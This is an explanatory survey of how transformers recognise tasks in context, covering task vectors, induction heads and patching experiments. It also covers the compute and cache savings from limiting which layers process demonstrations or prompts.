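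Suppose the model has read A B A B A. If it knows both chains from training, it can work out which one it is looking at. Four switches in a row have a probability of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ under the alternating chain and $0.1^4 = 0.0001$ under the sticky one, so the chain is almost certainly alternating and the next state is B with a probability of about 0.9. A model could also ignore the known chains and count. If A has appeared *n* times with a successor, *m* of those successors were B, and there are *C* states, the best estimate without knowledge of the training chains is

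$$P(\text{B after A}) = \frac{m + 1}{n + C} = \frac{2 + 1}{2 + 2} = 0.75$$

Recognition gets close to the right answer sooner than counting, but it fails on a chain that wasn't in the training set. If a third chain switched half the time, a model that knew only the first two would usually predict close to 0.9 or 0.1, while an estimate from counts would settle near 0.5.

The real chains had ten states, and the models read sequences of up to 256 states. With 128 chains in the training set, an ideal recognizer comes close to its best score after reading about 100 states, while ideal counting needs about 10,000 to match that score. Recognition therefore scores better than counting in training, provided that the model can store the chains in its weights.

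### One circuit averages, the other matches

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the recognition circuit, the first attention layer fetches the previous state, and the first feedforward block turns each neighbouring pair into a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer spreads its weight over the whole sequence and averages these vectors. The second feedforward block combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next one:

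$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is the task vector. In the two-chain example, $\lambda$ could be +1 for a pair of equal states and −1 for a pair of different ones. Over a long sequence, the average would approach 0.8 for the sticky chain and −0.8 for the alternating one. The feedforward block is needed because $\lambda$ can't be linear. A linear code would add one number for the first state and another for the second, so its average would depend only on how often A and B occur, and each occurs half the time in both chains.

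The other circuit is a statistical induction head, which has no task vector. Its first attention layer also fetches the previous state, but its second attends to positions where the previous state matches the current one. If the current state is A, it averages the states that followed earlier A's, which gives the counting estimate almost directly. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) had already described how two-layer transformers first predict from the overall frequency of each state, then switch abruptly to this solution.

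To test the task vector, Gibson and colleagues took a model trained on 128 chains and ran it on sequences from two different chains. They overwrote the second attention layer's output in one run with its output from the other. The model then predicted the next state from the current state of its own sequence, but with the other chain's transition probabilities. This patch separates the task from the query more cleanly than copying a whole hidden state does, because the current state reaches the second feedforward block by another route, which the patch doesn't overwrite.

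They also estimated how much information the task vector contains about the chain. Identifying one of *K* equally likely chains takes $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 1 bit for two chains and 7 bits for 128. The estimate rose towards this maximum during training, but for 64 chains it fell late in training, probably because of the estimation method. The estimate is based on an idealized average of the pair vectors over 128 states. The patching result is stronger evidence because it shows that the model uses the vector.

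The circuit diagram is less certain for larger sets of chains. Gibson and colleagues traced it in a model trained on 32 chains. Models trained on 64 or 128 performed poorly when restricted to the same connections, and restoring their performance took many more connections. Patching the task vector still worked in these models.

### How many tasks it takes

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, introduced this setting and found that the number of training chains affects which strategy a model uses. At one early point in training, the error on unfamiliar chains dropped abruptly once the training set reached 64 chains. With 128 chains, models learned to handle unfamiliar ones and later got worse at it. Gibson and colleagues explain the pattern with two thresholds:

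| Chains in training | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognition |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Matching first, recognition after longer training |
| Above about 7,000 | Matching only |

The lower threshold arises because the matching and recognition circuits compete during training. The matching circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while recognition takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on weakens the training signal for the other. Near 94 chains, among models that differed only in their random starting weights, some formed the matching circuit early and the rest never did. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous state tenfold roughly doubled the threshold. Supplying the chain's identity to the second feedforward block, which made recognition easier to learn, raised the threshold about tenfold.

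The upper threshold seems to come from a limit on storage. A simplified model of the recognition circuit could handle about ten times as many chains when its final feedforward block had two hidden layers instead of one, while a deeper first block made almost no difference. So looking up the right transition probabilities is harder than telling the chains apart. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long models take to switch back to recognition. The share of chains that models memorize, which already starts to fall at around 256 chains, gives a lower estimate of about 5,000. Both thresholds would change with the size of the model and the kind of task.

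A task vector can also represent a task the model hasn't memorized. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average evenly, which rules out matching. Models could still learn to predict unfamiliar chains if they trained on a large variety of chains and their hidden states had about 100 entries, enough for all the transition probabilities of a ten-state chain.

A single model can also do both jobs at once. Yan and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on sequences from loaded dice and from Markov chains. For familiar tasks, the hidden state was close to a weighted average of the task vectors, and the weights followed the probability of each task given the sequence. Information about unfamiliar tasks lay in directions almost perpendicular to these vectors, which appeared only when the training set was diverse enough. For large language models, they measured the share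 of variation within the space of known task vectors. This measure would miss information about unfamiliar tasks.

### What the circuits imply for cutting attention

In both circuits, the second attention layer has to read the context. Masking the context from that layer onward would leave the model with only the current and previous states. After that layer, the last position contains all the necessary information from the context, so any further layers could work without access to it. A plateau in a masking curve is therefore compatible with both circuits and doesn't show that the model has formed a task vector.

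When the current state changes from A to B at the next token, the matching circuit has to search the context again, because what followed A is little help in predicting what follows B. The recognition circuit's average, however, barely changes. A transformer still recomputes this average at each position, but software could in principle store $\varphi_n$, update it with each new pair and discard the earlier sequence. These are inferences from how the circuits work, since a two-layer model has no upper layers in which to test the mask.

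The label-copying heads that Halawi and colleagues found resemble the matching circuit, since both pick out earlier cases like the current one. Translation is more like recognition, because the demonstrations don't contain most of the words needed for the answer.

### When no separate stage forms

Other conditions matter besides the number of tasks. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-layer transformer on four regression tasks. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of four of them plus noise. The task determined which four, and the weights changed from prompt to prompt. Without noise, a model that recognizes the task needs only four examples to find the weights, while one that doesn't may need 16.

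The hidden states separated the four tasks clearly only from layer 5 onward. Partway through training, one task had its own cluster and the other three shared one. Patching in the average hidden state of another task from the shared cluster had little effect, but patching across the two clusters raised the error sharply. By the end of training, all four tasks had separate clusters, and patching in the average state of any other task raised the error. The model therefore began to treat tasks differently at the same time as their hidden states separated.

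The same kind of model showed no such separation on a mixture of ordinary linear regression, sparse linear regression and a slightly nonlinear version of linear regression. It performed well on all three, but its hidden states for the three tasks overlapped heavily. Han and colleagues suggest that one procedure solves all three, so distinguishing them would not help the model. Consistent with this, removing attention heads one by one showed that the three tasks rely on many of the same heads.

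To recognize a task, the model also needs a context it can summarize. Yan and colleagues built a counterexample whose task was a hidden string of balanced brackets, scattered one at a time among random digits. The next bracket depends on how far the string has progressed, which can't be determined from any fixed number of recent tokens. The hidden state didn't become a combination of task and current token, and the usual ways of defining a task vector failed.

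Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for task vectors in small models trained on three other problems. In the first, linear regression, the model had to predict a weighted sum of six inputs. In the second, it had to predict the sine of such a sum. In the third, it had to multiply a number by 1, 2 or 3, add 0, 1 or 2, and take the remainder after division by 1,000. The combinations of multiplier and added number give nine tasks. They tested for the vectors by patching, as Hendel and colleagues had done.

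In a three-layer model, the patch reduced the error on linear regression to about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing, though ordinary prompts with examples did somewhat better. This took 50 prompts per task, and with only one, the patched model did no better than chance. In models with five or six layers, no single layer gave a useful vector, although the models still solved the regression from examples. Yang and colleagues suspect that deeper models compute the answer directly from the examples without first storing the task, which would mean that a model can learn well in context without a recognition stage.

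The prompt format mattered just as much. Task vectors formed when inputs and outputs alternated, but none of four extraction methods found any when an arrow separated each input from its output. The arrow format does work in large language models. Yang and colleagues suggest that a large language model has already learned what an arrow means, while in a small model the arrow only adds a position. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports that task vectors emerge in linear transformers, a simplified type that is easier to analyse, when each example in the prompt has three parts.

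### Making the task vector form at a chosen layer

Restricting attention is one way to encourage a model to form a task vector. When Yang and colleagues allowed each token to attend only to the last three, five or seven positions, task vectors became clearer and more stable, though accuracy fell slightly. A model that can't look back at distant examples has to carry information about the task forward, which ordinary training doesn't require.

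They also added the patching test to the training objective. Let $P_i$ be a prompt with *i* examples followed by the next input, $h_i^{(\ell)}$ the hidden state at the *i*-th example after a chosen layer $\ell$, and *z* a placeholder token whose hidden state the patch replaces. With *E* as the prediction error, training minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[E\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + E\big(M([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, h_i^{(\ell)}),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big]$$

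The first term is the usual error when the model is given examples. The second is the error when it has only a new input and the copied vector.

Yang and colleagues tried layers 1, 3, 5 and 7 of an eight-layer model. After ordinary training, patching was almost useless. With the extra term, the patched model performed about as well as it did when given examples, if the chosen layer was in the middle of the model or later. Performance on ordinary prompts stayed about the same, and the models performed better when the task changed partway through a prompt. Training can therefore largely determine where a task vector forms, but the model needs a few layers to compute it.

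Yang and colleagues propose masking the examples above the chosen layer. The extra term makes the vector sufficient when there are no examples, but the upper layers can still use examples when they are present. The vector's sufficiency therefore doesn't show that masking would be harmless.

### Why the depths don't carry over

The layer where the task is clearest varies widely even among these small models:

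| Task | Layers in model | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chains | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Sine regression | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Multiply and add | 6 | 5 or 6 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Four-input regression | 12 | From 5 | 0.42 |

(Yang and colleagues give the fifth layer for the multiply-and-add task in their text and the last layer in a figure caption.)

The task vector appears at layer 2 because the model has only two layers and needs both, one attention layer to form pairs and another to average them. This circuit can't be used to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B finishes recognizing translation at layer 3 or layer 30, which only experiments on Llama itself can measure. A language model also has to work out what the words in a sentence mean before it can compare the sentence with its translation. That probably takes several layers, and a chain of ten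 symbols doesn't require it. Gibson and colleagues expect larger models to follow the same broad order, with early layers gathering evidence from the context and later ones applying the pooled result to new input.

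## Compute savings and single-layer fine-tuning

The masking experiments on translation suggest that a model's upper layers don't need the demonstrations. If so, software could skip processing the demonstrations in those layers. Sia and colleagues estimated how much computation this would save, and several later systems have tested related ways to reduce computation.

### Deriving the estimate

Count one unit of work each time one token passes through one layer. Suppose a prompt has *k* demonstrations and a query, each *t* tokens long, and the model has *n* layers. Full processing takes $n(k+1)t$ units. If the demonstrations stop after layer *r* while the query continues to the top, the model skips $(n-r)kt$ units. The share saved is

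$$\frac{(n-r)\,k\,t}{n\,(k+1)\,t} = \frac{n-r}{n}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}$$

The first factor is the share of layers that the demonstrations skip, and the second is their share of the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B with five demonstrations, Sia and colleagues set *r* to 14:

$$\frac{32-14}{32}\cdot\frac{5}{6} = 0.469$$

The paper's abstract gives the saving as 45%, and its discussion of efficiency gives it as approximately 50%. Both may be loose rounding. The value of *r* is also ambiguous, because a mask that starts at layer 14 leaves only 13 layers attending to the demonstrations, and setting *r* to 13 gives a saving of 49.5%.

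The estimate varies a good deal across the models in the translation experiments:

| Model | *r* | Layers | Saving with five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, French to English | 13 | 32 | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English to French | 16 | 32 | 41.7% |
| BLOOM 3B | 15–20 | 30 | 27.8–41.7% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 25 | 32 | 18.2% |

Adding demonstrations increases the compute savings, but only up to a limit. With *r* at 14, the savings for Llama 3.1 would be 28.1% with one demonstration and 53.6% with twenty, and could never exceed 56.3%, the share of layers skipped.

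The masking experiments do not reduce computation, because the software still processes the demonstrations at every layer and only blocks attention to them. In the masked layers, neither the query nor the translation attends to the demonstrations, so the demonstrations' hidden states can affect only one another, and removing them would not change the output. The accuracy results should therefore also hold for a version that skips this computation, including the feedforward blocks. Sia and colleagues report no timings, so they do not show how much time this would save.

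The formula also assumes that the query is as long as a demonstration, although only the demonstration includes a translation. If every sentence has 30 tokens, the five demonstrations take up 300 of the prompt's 330 tokens, and the saving on the prompt rises to 51%. Adding the 30 tokens of the new translation brings the demonstrations' share back to five-sixths, but the model generates those tokens one at a time, with a different amount of computation per token. The formula also leaves out instructions. Processing an instruction through every layer lowers the percentage saved, while stopping at the same layer as the demonstrations raises it. Sia and colleagues point out that deployed models often have very long instructions, so this method could save computation even without demonstrations.

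### Prompt processing and cache memory

Sia and colleagues use one formula for both speed and memory, but the two savings are separate. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains that computing speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decoding. Processing the demonstrations only up to layer 14 would reduce computation in prefill. It would also shrink the KV cache, which saves memory and reduces the data read for each new token.

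Llama 3.1 8B has 8 key-value heads per layer, each with keys and values of 128 entries, and each entry takes 2 bytes in 16-bit format. One token therefore needs

$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 4{,}096 \text{ bytes}$$

in each layer, where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. For 2,000 demonstration tokens, that comes to 262 MB over 32 layers and 115 MB over 14. By the same arithmetic, a million tokens take 131 GB. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ILRe*, give about 120 GB for this model, which agrees if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes.

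Saving 147 MB hardly matters for a single user, since the model's weights take about 16 GB. It matters more for a server handling 100 different prompts of this kind at once, where the demonstrations would take about 11 GB instead of 26 GB.

Many applications put the same demonstrations at the start of every prompt, which removes most of the compute saving. The serving program vLLM, for example, divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses the keys and values of blocks it has already processed. The model then processes the demonstrations once, and only the query for each later request. Stopping at layer 14 would reduce the computation for the first request but leave later requests almost unchanged. The cache saving remains, because the stored demonstrations still occupy memory and the model must still read them for every new token. If many requests share one stored copy,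 the memory is saved only once. An application that picks new demonstrations for each query can reuse much less, so it would benefit from both savings.

Whether reducing computation or cache memory helps more depends on the hardware. *SwiftKV* (Qiao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured how many tokens per second Llama 3.1 8B could handle on an Nvidia H100 under different memory limits. It compared the ordinary model with a version that does about half the prompt computation but stores a full cache, and with an idealized version that does all the computation but stores only one layer's worth of cache.

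| GPU memory | Ordinary model | Half the prompt computation | One layer of cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 22,900 | 31,000 | 25,100 |
| 40 GB | 20,600 | 27,300 | 25,200 |
| 20 GB | 10,800 | 12,200 | 25,200 |

With plenty of memory, halving the computation raised throughput by 35%, while nearly eliminating the cache raised it by only 10%. With 20 GB of memory, the smaller cache more than doubled throughput. The idealized version measures only speed, not how well a model would work with so little cache.

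### Stopping the whole prompt partway

The closest test of the proposal comes from Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*. In their version of Llama 3.1 8B, prompt tokens pass through only the first *K* layers, and generated tokens pass through all 32. Above layer *K*, a generated token can attend to other generated tokens and to the marker that opens the text, but to nothing else in the prompt. They trained the base model to follow instructions under this restriction, using 178,502 examples, and gave an unrestricted model the same training for comparison. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, with two of the categories shown separately:

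| Layers for the prompt | Average score | Code | Instruction following | Faster per generated token | Smaller cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.4 | 74.6 | 36.1 | – | – |
| 28 | 51.3 | 75.2 | 34.9 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 24 | 51.2 | 75.4 | 33.9 | 22% | 25.0% |
| 20 | 49.9 | 75.5 | 32.3 | 36% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 45.4 | 71.0 | 29.9 | 55% | 50.0% |

With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the first token arrived 1.33 times as fast as normal with 24 layers and 1.6 times as fast with 20. These speedups match the ratios 32/24 and 32/20, so the number of layers predicts the saving in prefill well, at least for prompts this long. Generation speeds up less because each new token still passes through every layer.

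The average score holds up with 24 layers and drops sharply with 16, whereas Llama 3.1 could translate without its demonstrations from about layer 14. One likely reason is that Oh and colleagues cut off the query along with everything else, and the masking experiments showed that Llama needs the query until a much later layer than the demonstrations. The broader range of tasks may also contribute. In the unrestricted model, the generated tokens' attention to the prompt was most selective at layers 13 to 15 for four of five kinds of task, which fits the earlier findings. For code it was most selective at layer 3, and the code score was also the least affected by shallow cut-offs.

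Without the opening marker, the 24-layer model scored 49.1 instead of 51.2 and sometimes repeated itself. Attention heads probably put their weight on the marker when no other token is useful, as they tend to do with separators in the demonstrations. The upper layers also still need attention for other purposes, since the average fell to 47.2 when Oh and colleagues stopped generated tokens from attending to one another above layer 24.

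Qiao and colleagues take a more cautious approach. Their prompt tokens also skip the later layers, but the software fills in the missing keys and values from the hidden state at the last layer it ran. If that is layer *l*, with output $x_{l+1}$, then

$$KV_j = W^{\,j}_{KV}\, x_{l+1} \quad \text{for every layer } j > l$$

where $W^{\,j}_{KV}$ is the matrix that layer *j* uses to compute keys and values. The later layers can therefore still read the whole prompt, in a less processed form. This works tolerably because hidden states change fairly little from layer to layer in the upper half. A short round of training, about three hours on eight H100s, adjusts the affected attention matrices to imitate the original model.

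Llama 3.1 8B averaged 73.7 on seven tests with no layers skipped, 73.6 when prompt tokens skipped a quarter of the layers, and 72.7 when they skipped half. Skipping 62.5% lowered the average by about 7 points. Qwen2.5 14B was more sensitive, and its average fell 7.4 points when prompt tokens skipped half the layers. With half the layers skipped, Llama processed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens per second on 2,000-token prompts and 1.8 to 1.9 times as many on 128,000-token prompts. The cache stays the same size unless the layers also share their entries.

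Both methods rely on the final layers being critical for choosing the next token but almost unimportant for encoding the prompt. *POP* (2026) measured this difference directly, but for prompts in general, so much of the saving may have little to do with recognizing a task.

### Keeping different amounts at different layers

*Efficient Multi-modal Long Context Learning for Training-free Adaptation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varies how many demonstration tokens each layer keeps, whereas a single cut-off keeps all of them below one layer and none above it. The method was tested on actual demonstrations, using prompts with up to 300 pictures, each with questions and answers, for Qwen2-VL 7B, a model that reads images and text. It starts at the top layer and works down. At each layer it keeps the 10% of demonstration tokens that the answers attend to most, and checks how much the model's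 output probabilities change. If they change too much, it tries 20%, then 50%, then all of the tokens.

On a test with 100 image classes and 200 demonstrations, this kept 22.4% of the stored tokens. Accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 62.6% for the full prompt, and inference time fell from 1,866 to 1,107 seconds. Two fixed-rule methods scored below 50% with the same amount of cache. But keeping only 15.7% of the tokens lowered accuracy to 57.7%, and on video description with 20 demonstrations, the score fell from 108.8 to 102.0.

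On both tasks that Ma and colleagues examined, layers 4, 8 and 14 needed to keep far more tokens than their neighbours, so the number kept didn't fall steadily towards the top layer. Cutting off the demonstrations at one layer would therefore waste space on some lower layers, where the model can do without most of them.

Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026), in *DepthKV*, asked the same question about long documents. They removed 60% of the cache, close to the 56% of demonstration entries that a cut after layer 14 would remove from Llama 3.1. Removing an equal share from every layer did a lot of harm, and spreading the cuts unevenly recovered some of the loss. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on two question-answering tests, with the best of three uniform methods and the best of five uneven ones:

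| Model and test | Full cache | Uniform cut | Uneven cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 72 | 47 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qasper | 65 | 58 | 64 |
| Gemma 7B, HotpotQA | 55 | 13 | 23 |
| Gemma 7B, Qasper | 50 | 6 | 40 |

Picking the best of five makes the uneven cuts look better than they are, and some of the five did no better than a uniform cut. No single way of spreading the cuts was best in every case. When the researchers cut the cache in one layer at a time, the most sensitive layers differed between models and between datasets.

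Fei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring a Layer-Wise Design Space for KV Cache Eviction*, found that uneven budgets across layers produced only small and inconsistent changes. Using different selection rules in different layers helped slightly more, by about 0.26 points on a benchmark of long prompts. He, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Task-KV*, varied the cache among heads within a layer, keeping it in full only for heads whose output stood out. They found that these heads change with the task. On summarization and synthetic tasks, their method roughly matched the full cache while using 40% of the memory.

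Liang and colleagues take the most extreme approach to using depth. They run a long text only through layer 3 of 32 in a long-context version of Llama 3.1 8B, and use the query's attention there to choose about 4,000 tokens. The full model then processes those tokens as a short prompt. On a retrieval benchmark with 128,000-token prompts, this scored 84.0, compared with 70.2 for the full text. They estimate a speed-up of about 180 times at a million tokens, extrapolating the time for the full text from runs of up to 256,000 tokens. Layer 3 only has to find the relevant passages, which all 32 layers then process, so these results don't show that the model recognizes its task by layer 3.

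### Prompts whose details matter

Removing the demonstrations from the upper layers hurts translation little, because the model needs only a general fact from them. It is harder to remove part of a prompt without hurting the output when that part contains a specific name, number or rule.

Some of the losses appear in lookup tasks. Oh and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on question answering to adapt it to their restriction, then asked it to find one fact hidden in a long text. It succeeded 99.6% of the time with 24 layers for the prompt and 88.8% with 16, while a model with the same training and no restriction scored 97.7%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answered from documents, exact answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4% with 24 layers and 39.2% with 16. *RidgeFill* (2026), which predicts the later layers' cache entries without any retraining, at first did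 poorly at finding facts hidden in text whose entries it had predicted. The method has to compute some tokens exactly, and choosing those tokens took most of the effort.

One comparison from Liang and colleagues separates the two kinds of prompt. With layer 3 as the selecting layer, they reduced the prompts of Llama 3.1 8B to 2,000 or 1,000 tokens:

| Task | Full prompt | 2,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
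|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions from labelled examples | 69.5 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| Finding the passage that matches a summary | 76.0 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

The model can do without most of the examples because they are largely interchangeable, but there is only one right passage. This method removes tokens from every layer, not just the upper ones, so the comparison shows which prompts are redundant but not how many layers must process them.

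Demonstrations can contain specific details, such as the agreed translation of a product name. A cut at layer 14 wouldn't hide these details completely, because the model could still look them up in the lower layers for every new token. The 88.8% with 16 layers suggests that simple lookups would usually still work, at least after retraining. Demonstrations with arbitrary labels are riskier to cut, because Qwen3 4B still relied on such labels in layers 21 to 29 of 36. Instructions about output format are also riskier, because they took effect only at layers 17 to 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

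A service that handles all of these types of prompt would have to set its cut-off for the most demanding type or choose a separate cut-off for each. If the safe cut-off for Llama 3.1 were layer 24 instead of layer 14, the estimated saving with five demonstrations would drop from 46.9% to 20.8%. None of these systems tests the original proposal, in which the model processes the demonstrations through only some of its layers and the query through all of them, with no change to its weights.

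### Removing attention heads

If the upper layers can ignore the demonstrations, perhaps the model can do without many of its attention heads altogether. Sia and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo and BLOOM by attaching a gate to every head, a number that multiplies the head's output. They trained only the gates, on 10,000 sentence pairs from the European Parliament, to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} \mathbf{1}[g_h \neq 0]$$

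where $g_h$ is the gate of head *h*. The second term charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for every head that stays on. A count like this has no useful gradient, so they trained with a smooth random approximation of it.

Only about 10% of the heads switched off, roughly 64 of 640 in GPT-Neo and 96 of 960 in BLOOM. In GPT-Neo they were mostly in the later layers, while in BLOOM they were spread throughout. Removing them lowered BLEU scores only slightly. With five demonstrations, the score fell from 24.3 to 24.1 for English to French, and from 25.9 to 25.8 for English to Portuguese, which the gates had not been trained on.

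Sia and colleagues conclude that the model can do without attention to the demonstrations but still needs most of its heads. Earlier researchers had removed up to 90% of the heads from models built only for translation. Sia and colleagues suggest that general training explains the difference, but leave the question open. Their conclusion agrees with the later finding that generated tokens must keep attending to one another in the upper layers. It is also compatible with the very small groups of translation heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified, because a head that carries no information about the task may still help to produce grammatical French.

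The 10% figure depends on the method, as Sia and colleagues acknowledge. A larger penalty per head would switch off more heads but reduce quality somewhat, and retraining the remaining weights might allow even more heads to be switched off. They chose the penalty that worked best on held-out data, which favours keeping heads. They also didn't run the test on Llama 3.1, the model with the largest estimated saving.

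### Fine-tuning one layer

Fine-tuning can remove the demonstrations from the prompt entirely. Sia and colleagues used it to ask which layer is the best place to tell Llama 3.1 8B that its task is translation. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix *W* frozen and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\rho}\, B A$$

*B* has only $\rho$ columns and *A* has $\rho$ rows. With $\rho = 8$, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sia and colleagues applied the correction to the output matrix of the attention block in a single layer and froze everything else. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers, in the base and instruction-tuned models and in both directions between English and French.

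The training data were 400 or 800 sentence pairs with no instruction, which is far too few to teach a model French. The model scores close to zero without training or demonstrations, so an improvement means the correction has made it translate.

Training worked best in the early to middle layers, and corrections in the late layers had much less effect. With 400 French-to-English pairs, training succeeded mostly around layers 10 to 15. With 400 English-to-French pairs, it failed at every layer, which fits the other evidence that French output needs a stronger signal.

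Sia and colleagues place the peak strictly before the layers where the model locates the task. This doesn't quite hold for French to English, where the masking curve levels off at about layer 13, inside the range from 10 to 15. The general pattern still makes sense, because a correction at layer 12 can push the hidden states towards translation while most of the layers are still to come, whereas few layers remain to act on a correction at layer 28. Similarly, a task vector works only if it is inserted before the model processes the query.

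The same reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, that a small change has more influence when more layers follow it. This would explain why fine-tuning a late layer fails, even if task recognition plays no special role. It would not explain why the peak is at layers 10 to 15 instead of layer 1, so the drop in the early layers is more informative than the drop in the late ones.

Sia and colleagues ran a small experiment, with two random seeds and one language pair, and kept the default training settings throughout. Halving the data also halved the amount of training. With batches of 32 and at most 50 passes through the data, 800 pairs allow 1,250 weight updates and 400 pairs allow about 650. Fine-tuning some layers on 400 pairs may have failed because training stopped too soon, and a higher learning rate might have made it succeed. Sia and colleagues limit their advice to very light fine-tuning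 that only has to direct the model to a task it can already do.

For such a task, fine-tuning could save more than stopping the demonstrations partway through the layers. Removing five demonstrations shortens the prompt by five-sixths at every layer, which saves 83% by the same count that gave 46.9%. But fine-tuning requires a round of training for every task. Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches on images, though they applied LoRA in the usual way rather than to one layer. On image classification, compressed demonstrations scored 63.7% and LoRA scored 61.1%. On questions that require outside knowledge, LoRA scored higher, with 60.9% to 58.7%. Preparing the compressed demonstrations took 144 seconds, and LoRA training took 234.
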